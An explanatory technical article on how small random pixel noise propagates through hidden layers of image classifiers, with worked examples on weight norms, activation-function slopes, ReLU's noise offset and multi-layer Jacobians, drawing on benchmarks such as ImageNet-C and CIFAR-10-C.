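# How small input noise changes hidden-layer activations in image classifiers, and how network design affects it

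## Image classifiers, hidden layers and input noise

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. Training on labelled example images sets the adjustable numbers in these layers, called weights. The layers between the pixels and the final scores are the hidden layers, and the numbers they pass on are activations. When a camera sensor adds a small random error to each pixel, nearly all of the activations change a little. In some networks these changes shrink on the way to the last layer and the label stays the same. In others they grow, or they stay small but still change the label because the top scores were close.

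### From pixels to class scores

A colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 (8 bits each), for red, green and blue. Software usually divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 pixel image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

In the simplest kind of network, the multilayer network, every unit of a layer receives all the numbers from the layer before. The unit multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. This weighted sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the result is its activation. If a stands for the incoming numbers, W for the table of weights, b for the biases and φ for the nonlinear function, a layer computes

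z = Wa + b, and then a′ = φ(z).

In the first layer, a is the image. The last layer has one unit per class and usually no φ, and its outputs are the class scores. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the same definition. Without φ, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

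In a made-up example, an image has four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the hidden layer has two units.

- Unit 1 has weights 1, −1, 2 and 0 and bias −0.5. Its pre-activation is 0.2 − 0.6 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 0.9.
- Unit 2 has weights −1, 1, −1 and 0.5 and no bias. Its pre-activation is −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3.

If φ replaces negative numbers with zero, the activations are 0.9 and 0. Suppose the "cat" score is the first activation plus half the second, and the "dog" score is 1.4, minus half the first activation, plus twice the second. Cat scores 0.90 and dog scores 0.95, so the network predicts "dog", which we assume is correct. The margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, is 0.05.

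Adding noise of +0.05, −0.03, +0.02 and −0.04 to the pixels changes the pre-activations to 1.02 and −0.42. Both have moved by 0.12, but the second is still negative, so its activation stays at 0 and its change doesn't affect the class scores. The change in the first unit raises the cat score to 1.02 and lowers the dog score to 0.89, so the prediction flips from dog to cat. If the constant in the dog score were 2.0 instead of 1.4, the same noise would lower the dog score from 1.55 to 1.49, and the prediction would still be dog.

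The activation shift of a layer is the difference between its activations for the noisy image and for the clean one. For an image x and noise η,

Δa′ = a′(x + η) − a′(x).

In the example, the difference is (0.12, 0). Yoon and Lim (2025), in *LayerAct*, call the size of this difference "activation fluctuation". They compute it by adding the absolute changes of all units in the layer, which gives 0.12 here.

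### Four activation functions

The function φ is usually element-wise, meaning it acts on each unit's pre-activation separately. Four such functions matter most for input noise.

| Function | Formula | z = −3 | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.995 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
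| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 2.996 |

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input for positive ones. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that stays strictly between −1 and 1. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed SiLU in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that play Tetris and Atari games. SiLU is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs, but it dips below zero for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. GELU, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, has a similar but shallower dip. The Φ in its formula is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z.

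SiLU and GELU are closely related. *Three Decades of Activations*, a 2024 survey of 400 activation functions, approximates GELU as z / (1 + e^(−1.702z)), which is SiLU with a steeper S-curve. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) groups ReLU with them, since all three functions multiply z by the probability that z exceeds a random threshold. The threshold is fixed at zero for ReLU, follows a logistic distribution for SiLU, and follows a normal distribution for GELU.

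An activation function is saturated where its curve is so flat that a change in the pre-activation hardly changes the output. ReLU saturates completely below zero, while SiLU and GELU saturate almost completely for strongly negative inputs, as does tanh at both ends. Yoon and Lim point out that a shift in a ReLU unit's pre-activation leaves its output unchanged only if the pre-activation is negative both before and after the noise is added, as with unit 2 above.

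### Convolution, pooling and normalization

A convolutional network applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of the image, because an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. This uses fewer weights than connecting every unit to every pixel. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. The equations z = Wa + b and a′ = φ(z) still hold, but most entries of W are zero and the rest are repeated filter weights.

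One example is the small network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on 32-by-32 colour images. Its first layer has 96 filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Each unit sums 27 weighted numbers (nine pixels in three colours), and the layer turns 3,072 pixel values into 96 × 32 × 32 = 98,304 activations. In the next two layers, which are the same size, each unit sums 864 weighted numbers (nine positions in 96 channels). A pooling step then halves the height and width of the grid. Three layers of 192 filters and a second pooling step reduce the grid to 8 by 8, and three more layers reduce it to 6 by 6. The network then averages each of the 192 channels over its 36 positions, and the output layer turns those averages into ten class scores. Pixel noise passes through nine rounds of weighted sums and nonlinearities before this averaging.

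Pooling replaces a small window of activations with one number. Average pooling takes their mean and max pooling takes the largest, so a window holding 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 becomes 0.4 under average pooling and 0.7 under max pooling. The network just described uses max pooling twice in the middle and average pooling at the end.

Many networks also normalize, typically between the weighted sum and the activation function. A normalization layer subtracts a mean μ from each pre-activation, divides by a standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

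n = γ(z − μ)/s + β.

The variants differ in how they compute μ and s. Batch normalization estimates them for each channel over a batch of training images and stores them for use at test time. Layer normalization recomputes them for each image over all units of the layer.

Vision transformers, a more recent design than convolutional networks, first cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. The patch embedding then turns each patch into a list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values. Later layers mix the patches through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. The patch embedding plays the same role as the first filters in a convolutional network, and both are called the "stem".

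### Three kinds of random noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed random number to every pixel value. Its strength is the standard deviation σ, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For an 8-bit pixel, whose values run from 0 to 255, σ = 0.05 is a standard deviation of about 13, so a pixel of value 120 lands between 107 and 133 about two-thirds of the time.

Shot noise comes from the fact that light arrives in discrete photons, so a sensor counts slightly different numbers of them each time. Impulse noise turns scattered pixel values fully dark or fully bright, as bit errors can. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, write out all three for a pixel value x between 0 and 1:

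- Gaussian: x + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.
- Shot: k/c, with k drawn from a Poisson distribution of mean cx. A smaller c means fewer photons and more noise.
- Impulse: 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and otherwise x unchanged.

They then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1 and round it to 8 bits. Shot noise has variance x/c, so it is strongest in bright areas and leaves a black pixel black. Clipping has a side effect on Gaussian noise: at a black pixel only the positive half of the noise survives, so its average there is no longer zero. (ReLU does the same thing to noise inside the network.)

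### Random noise and optimized perturbations

Much of the research on fragile classifiers studies a different kind of change, the adversarial perturbation, which an attacker computes from the network itself to cause an error. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average-case performance, the share of typical damaged images that a network classifies correctly, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance, the share it still classifies correctly after the most harmful small change.

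Random noise must be much larger than an optimized perturbation to change a classifier's prediction. An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, near a boundary where the predicted class changes. An optimized perturbation points toward the nearest point on that boundary, while random noise is spread over all d dimensions, with only about 1/√d of its length in that direction. Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise must therefore be longer than the smallest optimized perturbation by a factor of the order of √d, provided the boundary is not too curved, and their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports the same scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise. The factor √d is about 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 388 for a 224-by-224 one.

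Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 typically moves an image only about 0.05 towards a flat boundary, regardless of the number of pixels. An optimized perturbation can cover that distance by changing each value of a 32-by-32 image by about a quarter of one 8-bit step, which is too small to see. A network that withstands visible noise may therefore still fail against an invisible optimized change, so results on one are weak evidence about the other.

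However, even an attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor from √d to 10.

### The benchmarks

Studies in this area often use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly process them at 224 by 224 pixels.

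Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which are corrupted copies of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 evaluation images. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five severities each. Only three types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). Four are blurs, four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. They also supplied four extra types, including speckle noise, which gets stronger as pixel brightness increases. Studies on CIFAR-10-C often use all 19 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the CIFAR-10-C files as *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), with all 10,000 test images at each severity.

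Cohen and Gilmore list the ImageNet-C noise settings. The figures in brackets give the Gaussian noise settings in 8-bit steps and the shot noise settings as the standard deviation at a mid-grey pixel before clipping.

| Severity | Gaussian σ | Shot c | Impulse, share of values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 (20 steps) | 60 (0.09) | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 (31) | 25 (0.14) | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 (46) | 12 (0.20) | 9% |
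| 4 | 0.26 (66) | 5 (0.32) | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 (97) | 3 (0.41) | 27% |

CIFAR-10-C is much milder, with Gaussian σ from 0.04 to 0.10, so "severity 5" means quite different things on the two benchmarks.

The standard score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error. For each of the 15 corruptions, a network's error rates are summed over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios, in percent. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, scores 76.7. Its scores on individual corruptions range from 57 for brightness to 89 for one of the blurs, with the three noises at 80 to 83. Work on CIFAR-10-C more often reports plain accuracy averaged over corruptions and severities. Noise makes up only about a fifth of either average, so a network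 can improve its average through fog and blur alone. The separate noise scores are therefore more useful for questions about noise.

### The same noise in different networks

Even mild noise lowers accuracy considerably. Cohen and Gilmore's baseline, an unmodified 40-layer network, correctly classifies 91.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images (its clean accuracy) and 68.8% under the Gaussian noise of CIFAR-10-C (its noisy accuracy).

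The accuracy lost to noise also varies widely between networks with similar accuracy on clean images. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with and without strong Gaussian noise (σ between 0.2 and 0.44). Two of the vision transformers score 78.84% and 78.42% on clean images, but under noise the first drops to 59.22% and the second to 30.50%.

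The same kind of pixel change is far more damaging to the second network. The two models differ in size, input resolution (224 pixels a side against 384) and training data, so comparing them does not identify the cause. Accuracy alone also does not show whether the noise grew inside the second model's hidden layers or whether its activations shifted by a similar amount but its margins at the output were smaller.

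## Mathematical analysis of one layer: weights, slopes and saturation

A layer's weighted sum turns noise in the pixels into changes in the pre-activations, and its activation function then passes on all, some or none of each change. For a single layer, both steps are simple enough to calculate exactly.

The examples below reuse the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4) and noise (+0.05, −0.03, +0.02 and −0.04) from the introduction, but add a third unit to the layer.

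| Unit | Weights | Bias | Clean pre-activation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1, 2, 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.12 |
| 2 | −1, 1, −1, 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0, −1, 1, −1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.09 |

### Noise in the weighted sum

The pre-activations are Wx + b for a clean image x and W(x + η) + b once noise η is added. The difference is Wη, so the same noise shifts the pre-activations by the same amount whatever the image x or the biases b.

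For one unit with weights w₁ to w_d, the shift is δ = w₁η₁ + … + w_dη_d. Its square contains terms such as w₁²η₁² and cross terms such as w₁w₂η₁η₂. If the noise values are independent with mean zero, the cross terms average to zero, and each squared noise value averages σ². Therefore

E[δ²] = σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²).

The squared weights of unit 1 add up to 6, so noise with σ = 0.05 shifts its pre-activation by 0.05 × √6 = 0.122 in a typical case. The shift of 0.12 in the table is an ordinary one. The same calculation gives 0.090 for unit 2 and 0.087 for unit 3. Adding up all the units of the layer gives

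E‖Wη‖² = σ²‖W‖_F².

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the length computed from all the weights in the table W. The squared weights here sum to 6 + 3.25 + 3 = 12.25, so ‖W‖_F is 3.5 and the typical length of the shift is 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175. Here and below, typical length means the root-mean-square length. The derivation doesn't need the noise to be Gaussian. For shot noise, whose variance at a pixel is x/c, each squared weight is multiplied by the variance of its own pixel.

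The output noise depends on the squares of the weights, so changing their signs changes the signal but not the noise. A filter that averages a 2-by-2 patch has four weights of ¼, and one that responds to vertical edges can have two weights of ¼ and two of −¼. Both reduce pixel noise from σ to σ/2. On a flat patch of brightness 0.6, the averaging filter outputs 0.6 and the edge filter outputs 0. On a vertical edge between 0.8 and 0.4, the averaging filter outputs 0.6 and the edge filter outputs 0.2.

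The shifts of different units are correlated because the units take the same pixels as input. The covariance of two shifts is σ² times the sum of the products of the two units' corresponding weights. For units 1 and 2 that sum is −4, which gives a correlation of −0.91, so their activations usually move in opposite directions. In a convolutional layer, a 3-by-3 filter covers six of the same nine pixels when it moves one position along, so its outputs at neighbouring positions tend to move together if its weights are similar to one another.

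The Frobenius norm describes how much noise grows on average over random directions, but noise in the worst direction can grow much more. A weight matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, called a singular value. A perturbation along the most stretched direction grows by the largest singular value, written ‖W‖₂. This is also the layer's Lipschitz constant before the activation function, which is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between any two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) sets this out for both fully connected and convolutional layers.

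The two norms are linked because ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values. Random noise on d inputs has typical length σ√d, and a layer typically multiplies this length by ‖W‖_F/√d, the root-mean-square of the singular values (counting a zero for each independent direction that the layer maps to zero). In the three-unit layer this factor is 3.5/2 = 1.75, while the largest singular value is 3.29. The difference is greater when a layer has many inputs but few large singular values. With 100 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0.5, random noise grows by a factor of 1.12 and the worst perturbation by a factor of 10. A bound based on the largest singular value also holds for random noise, but it can greatly overstate the effect.

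### Signal and noise through the same weights

A longer shift matters less if the signal has grown by more. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, defined a quantity that compares the two. The noise sensitivity of a layer W at an input x is

ψ(W, x) = E[ ‖W(x + ‖x‖η) − Wx‖² / ‖Wx‖² ],

where each entry of η is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 1. Multiplying the noise by ‖x‖ makes ψ independent of the brightness of the image. Their proposition is that

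ψ(W, x) = ‖W‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖².

Since W is linear, the difference in the numerator is ‖x‖Wη, and its average squared length is ‖x‖²‖W‖_F² by the formula derived above with σ = 1. The denominator does not depend on the noise, so dividing by it gives the result. Because ‖Wx‖ is at most ‖W‖₂‖x‖, ψ is at least ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂². This lower bound is the stable rank of W, roughly the number of directions that the layer stretches strongly.

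Applying the proposition to pixel noise means comparing the relative shift before and after the layer. The squared ratio of noise to signal is σ²d/‖x‖² before the layer and σ²‖W‖_F²/‖Wx‖² after it. Dividing the second by the first gives ψ/d, so the relative shift shrinks if ψ is below d, the number of inputs, and grows if ψ is above it. Equivalently, the relative shift shrinks when the layer stretches this image more than it stretches a random direction.

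A 2×2 layer makes this concrete. Let the first unit have weights 2 and 1 and the second weights 1 and 2. The layer stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1, and ‖W‖_F² is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. Two inputs of the same length then fare very differently under noise with σ = 0.05:

| Input | Relative noise before | Output | ψ | Relative noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 10% | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.1 | 7.5% |
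| (0.5, −0.5) | 10% | (0.5, −0.5) | 10 | 22% |

The noise after the layer has the same typical length, 0.158, in both rows, so only the signal differs. The layer triples the first input, which lies along the strong direction, but increases the noise by a factor of only 2.24 because the noise is spread evenly over both directions.

For the four-pixel image, Wx is (1.4, −0.3, −0.1), which gives ψ = 8.1 with only four inputs, and the relative noise rises from 8.5% to 12%. Adding the biases does not change the shift, but it changes the pre-activations to 0.9, −0.3 and 0, which raises the relative noise to 18%. The proposition leaves out biases, and this omission can matter a good deal when they are large.

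Measurements by Arora and colleagues suggest that training makes layers favour real images in this way. If a layer's weights are independent random numbers, no direction is special, so ψ is close to d and the relative noise passes through almost unchanged. To test trained layers, they measured the layer cushion, the largest number μ such that ‖Wx‖ is at least μ‖W‖_F‖x‖ for every training image, where x is the layer's input for that image. The noise sensitivity at the least favourable training image is then 1/μ². In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the cushions were much larger than in the same network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer on. The cushions were also larger in an AlexNet trained with correct labels than in one trained with randomly shuffled labels.

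So training on real labels seems to align the weights with the signal. However, this evidence comes from adding fresh, independent noise to hidden layers. After pixel noise passes through the first layer, the shifts of neighbouring units are correlated, and they may lie along directions that the next layer stretches strongly. The Frobenius formula needs a correction for these correlations.

### The slope of the activation function

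A small shift δ in the pre-activation changes the activation by about φ′(z)δ, where z is the clean pre-activation and φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function there. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which has a maximum of 1 at z = 0.

The slopes of SiLU and GELU can exceed 1. GELU is z · Φ(z), so its slope is Φ(z) + z · p(z), where p(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density. The derivative of this slope is p(z)(2 − z²), so the slope peaks at 1.129 when z = √2. For SiLU, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives a peak of 1.0998 near z = 2.40, where z · tanh(z/2) = 2. Luo and colleagues list nearly the same maxima, 1.1 for SiLU and 1.13 for GELU, and checked their table numerically by searching for the steepest point.

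| Function | Slope at −3 | at −1 | at 1 | at 3 | Largest slope | Root-mean-square slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| tanh | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.68 |
| SiLU | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| GELU | −0.01 | −0.08 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.68 |

The largest slope limits large shifts as well as small ones, because the change in φ between two points cannot exceed their distance times the steepest slope between them. ReLU and tanh therefore never enlarge an absolute shift, in a single unit or in a whole layer, and SiLU and GELU enlarge it by at most 10% and 13%.

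These limits are a poor guide to which function handles noise best. The last column of the table is calculated for pre-activations that follow a standard normal distribution, with small noise of the same strength added to every unit. All four functions then shrink the noise, SiLU the most, but they also shrink the signal. The ratio of the noise to the typical size of the clean signal is multiplied by 1.00 for ReLU, 1.03 for SiLU, 1.04 for GELU and 1.09 for tanh. These differences are small and depend on the assumed spread. If the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the factor for tanh rises to about 1.45, because saturation caps the strong signals while units near zero still pass on their noise in full.

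Even ReLU can increase the noise relative to the signal. Suppose two units have pre-activations of −2 and 0.1, and noise raises the second to 0.2. Before ReLU, the shift of 0.1 is 5% of the signal's length. ReLU sets the first unit to zero, so the same shift is then 100% of the remaining signal. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, only the weights can increase the absolute shift, but the relative shift can also grow because ReLU removes signal.

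Slopes and weights combine into one matrix, the Jacobian, which turns a very small input change into the output change. For one layer, it is W with each unit's weights multiplied by that unit's slope. The typical shift after the activation function is σ times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. With ReLU, only the weights of active units count toward this norm. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied this measure to whole networks and found that trained ones are less sensitive near their training data.

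### Rectified noise

When a pre-activation is near zero, ReLU turns zero-mean noise into noise with a positive mean, whereas the slope rule predicts that the mean stays zero. For example, Unit 3 has a clean pre-activation of 0, so ReLU passes positive noise and blocks negative noise, which raises the average activation.

If the noisy pre-activation is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, its average after ReLU is

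s ∫₀^∞ u · p(u) du = s · p(0) = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.399s.

The integral is easy because u · p(u) is the derivative of −p(u). The average of the squared activation is s²/2, since ReLU keeps half of a symmetric distribution and replaces the rest with zero. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

s²/2 − s²/(2π) ≈ 0.341s².

ReLU thus removes about two-thirds of the variance but raises the mean. For unit 3, s is 0.087, so its activation averages 0.035 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.051.

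When the clean pre-activation is m instead of zero, the average becomes m · Φ(m/s) + s · p(m/s). *Natural-Parameter Networks* (2016) gives this formula together with the matching one for the variance. Frey and Hinton had reported such closed forms for ReLU first, according to *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026). In units of s:

| Clean pre-activation | Clean activation | Average noisy activation | Standard deviation |
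|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.98 |

The offset is always positive and almost vanishes once the clean value is two standard deviations from zero on either side. Units 1 and 2, at 7.3 and −3.3 standard deviations, have almost no offset. The offset mainly affects units whose filter matches nothing in the image, such as an edge filter over clear sky. Averaging many such units reduces the random part of the noise but not the offset, so the offset matters for networks that pool. By the same arithmetic, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.38, the strongest in ImageNet-C, brightens a black pixel by about 0.15 on average after clipping.

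GELU also produces a positive offset, but a much smaller one when the noise is weak, because GELU is smooth at zero and so nearly linear over a small range, whereas ReLU has a sharp corner there at any scale. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) derives GELU's exact average under Gaussian input. At a clean pre-activation of zero, this average is 0.399s²/√(1 + s²), which is proportional to s² for small s. For unit 3 it is 0.003, a tenth or less of ReLU's offset. At s = 1 the two offsets are much closer, at 0.28 for GELU and 0.40 for ReLU. SiLU behaves like GELU, with an offset of about s²/4 for weak noise.

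With tanh, noise adds no average offset when the clean pre-activation is zero, as in a blank region of the image. Noise values u and −u are equally likely, and their outputs cancel because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The same holds for any odd function with symmetric noise. Away from zero, the curve flattens, so noise that pushes the pre-activation outwards changes the output less than noise that pushes it inwards, and the average output moves towards zero. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an exact formula for a similar odd S-shaped function, 2Φ(z) − 1. If the clean pre-activation is m and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average output is 2Φ(m/√(1 + s²)) − 1. At m = 1 the clean output is 0.68, and noise with s = 1 lowers the average to 0.52.

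Kuang and Lin also proved that, for smooth functions, the error from using slopes alone generally falls with the square of the noise's standard deviation as the noise shrinks, because the slope rule leaves out this movement of the average. If the calculation uses the exact means and covariances, the error falls with the fourth power, so halving the standard deviation cuts the error about 16-fold instead of 4-fold.

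### From hidden activations to class scores

The averages above are enough to calculate the average class scores of a network with one hidden layer. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem's *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input* calls this an affine-ReLU-affine network (an affine step is a weighted sum plus a bias). To get the average score for a class, multiply each hidden unit's average activation by its weight for that class, add up the results, and add the class's bias. This is exact for Gaussian noise around any image, even when the shifts of the hidden units are correlated.

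In the introduction, the cat score was 0.90 and the dog score 0.95. Suppose the cat score also includes twice the activation of unit 3. This adds nothing on the clean image, where unit 3 is at zero. Under noise with σ = 0.05, unit 3 averages 0.035, which raises the average cat score by 0.069 to 0.97. The average dog score stays at 0.95, so the offset from this one unit reverses the order of the average scores.

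The variance of the scores is harder to calculate because it depends on how the activations vary together. Bibi and colleagues derived an exact variance only for input with mean zero and a first layer without biases, so their formula does not describe noise around an actual photograph. They still applied it to deeper networks by replacing the layers before and after one ReLU with linear approximations. On a small network trained to read handwritten digits, the calculated averages were within about 10% of the simulated ones for most classes, but the calculated variances were mostly about twice the simulated ones. *Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) later removed both restrictions from the variance formula, and Kuang and Lin extended exact covariances to GELU and to layers with shortcut connections.

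Ignoring the correlations can make the variance estimate badly wrong. Kuang and Lin give the example of a hidden layer of m identical copies of one noisy number, which the output layer averages. If the copies are treated as independent, the calculated variance of the average is 1/m of the original variance, but the actual variance is unchanged.

### Saturation and the two-term formula

Yoon and Lim split the shift of a unit into two parts. They write the activation function as φ(z) = z · q(z), where q is the threshold probability from the introduction: a step from 0 to 1 for ReLU, the logistic curve for SiLU and Φ(z) for GELU. If noise changes z to z + δ, then

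φ(z + δ) − φ(z) = z · [q(z + δ) − q(z)] + δ · q(z + δ).

The first term is the old pre-activation times the change in the factor, and the second is the noise times the new factor. With SiLU, unit 1 goes from 0.9 to 1.02 and its factor rises from 0.711 to 0.735. The two terms are 0.9 × 0.024 = 0.022 and 0.12 × 0.735 = 0.088, for a total shift of 0.110. In unit 2 they are +0.009 and −0.048, so they partly cancel. Since the factor q rises with z, the terms add when z is positive and oppose each other when z is negative. This is how the slopes of SiLU and GELU can exceed 1 on the positive side and drop below 0 on the negative side.

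The whole three-unit layer then comes out as follows (the fluctuation is the sum of the absolute shifts):

| Function | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Fluctuation | Share of the clean activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | −0.120 | 0.090 | 0.33 | 28% |
| ReLU | 0.120 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.21 | 23% |
| tanh | 0.054 | −0.106 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 25% |
| SiLU | 0.110 | −0.039 | 0.047 | 0.20 | 25% |
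| GELU | 0.129 | −0.027 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 24% |

SiLU has the smallest absolute shift, but its clean activations are also the smallest, and its shift relative to them is the largest by a narrow margin. A ranking by absolute shift can therefore reverse when the shift is measured relative to the clean activations.

Both terms are almost zero in a saturated unit, where q is close to zero before and after the noise. Yoon and Lim therefore argue that an element-wise function protects some images much better than others. An image that saturates most units in a layer will show little fluctuation, but nothing in an element-wise function prevents another image from saturating only a few. They consider this variation between images the main weakness of element-wise functions, and it led them to functions that take the whole layer as input.

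They also trained a network with one layer of 512 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured fluctuations under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the noise also had a mean of 1, SiLU fluctuated slightly more than ReLU. This may be because when noise pushes a unit's input from −1 to 0, its output stays at 0 under ReLU but rises from −0.27 to 0 under SiLU.

The argument about saturation is sound for absolute shifts, but its upper bound is loose. The bound limits the change in q to K|δ|, where K is the steepest slope of q, and so allows a unit with positive z to shift by up to (Kz + 1)|δ|. For SiLU, K is ¼, so the bound at z = 8 is 3|δ|, although the actual shift is almost exactly |δ|. The bound does not cover ReLU, because ReLU's q jumps from 0 to 1 and has no finite K.

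A second difficulty is that saturation removes signal along with noise. In a ReLU layer of 500 units where noise changes each active unit by 0.1 on average, an image with 100 active units has a total fluctuation of 10, and one with 300 has a total fluctuation of 30. If the active units have a mean activation of 1 for both images, the clean activations add up to 100 and 300, so the relative shift is 10% in each case.

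## Mathematical analysis of many layers: when a shift grows or shrinks with depth

In a deep network, the shift in one layer's output becomes the noise in the next layer's input, so small changes in its length compound with depth. If each layer lengthens the shift by 10%, it is about 117 times as long after 50 layers. If each layer shortens it by 10%, about 0.5% of its original length remains.

### A product of Jacobians

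With the slopes of the activation function written as a diagonal matrix D, the one-layer rule for small noise gives the shift after layer l as

Δa_l ≈ D_l W_l Δa_{l−1}.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, use this recursion for the shifts that corrupted images cause. Applying it from the pixels up to layer L gives

Δa_L ≈ D_L W_L … D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 η.

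The long product is the Jacobian J of all L layers together. It differs from image to image because the slopes depend on the clean pre-activations. As with a single layer, the typical length of the shift is σ‖J‖_F. But ‖J‖_F depends on which directions each layer stretches, so it cannot be calculated from the Frobenius norms of the separate layers alone.

The 2×2 layer from the previous section, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1. We now add a second layer and assume all units are active, so the slopes are 1. The second layer can be a copy of the first, or it can have weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which swap the strong and weak directions.

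| Second layer | Total stretch along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) | Typical growth of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 9 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Directions swapped | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each layer alone typically lengthens independent noise by a factor of √5. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined growth of 5, which is wrong in both cases because the noise is no longer independent when it reaches the second layer. It lies mostly along (1, 1), so its growth there depends on what the second layer does to that direction.

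### The Lipschitz bound and why it is loose

There is a simple way to get a guarantee without following directions. No layer can stretch anything by more than its largest singular value ‖W‖₂ times the steepest slope of its activation function, so the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of these numbers. With ReLU or tanh the steepest slope is 1, and the bound is

‖W_1‖₂ × ‖W_2‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂.

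Ten layers of norm 2 therefore allow a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With GELU the bound is about 3.4 times larger still.

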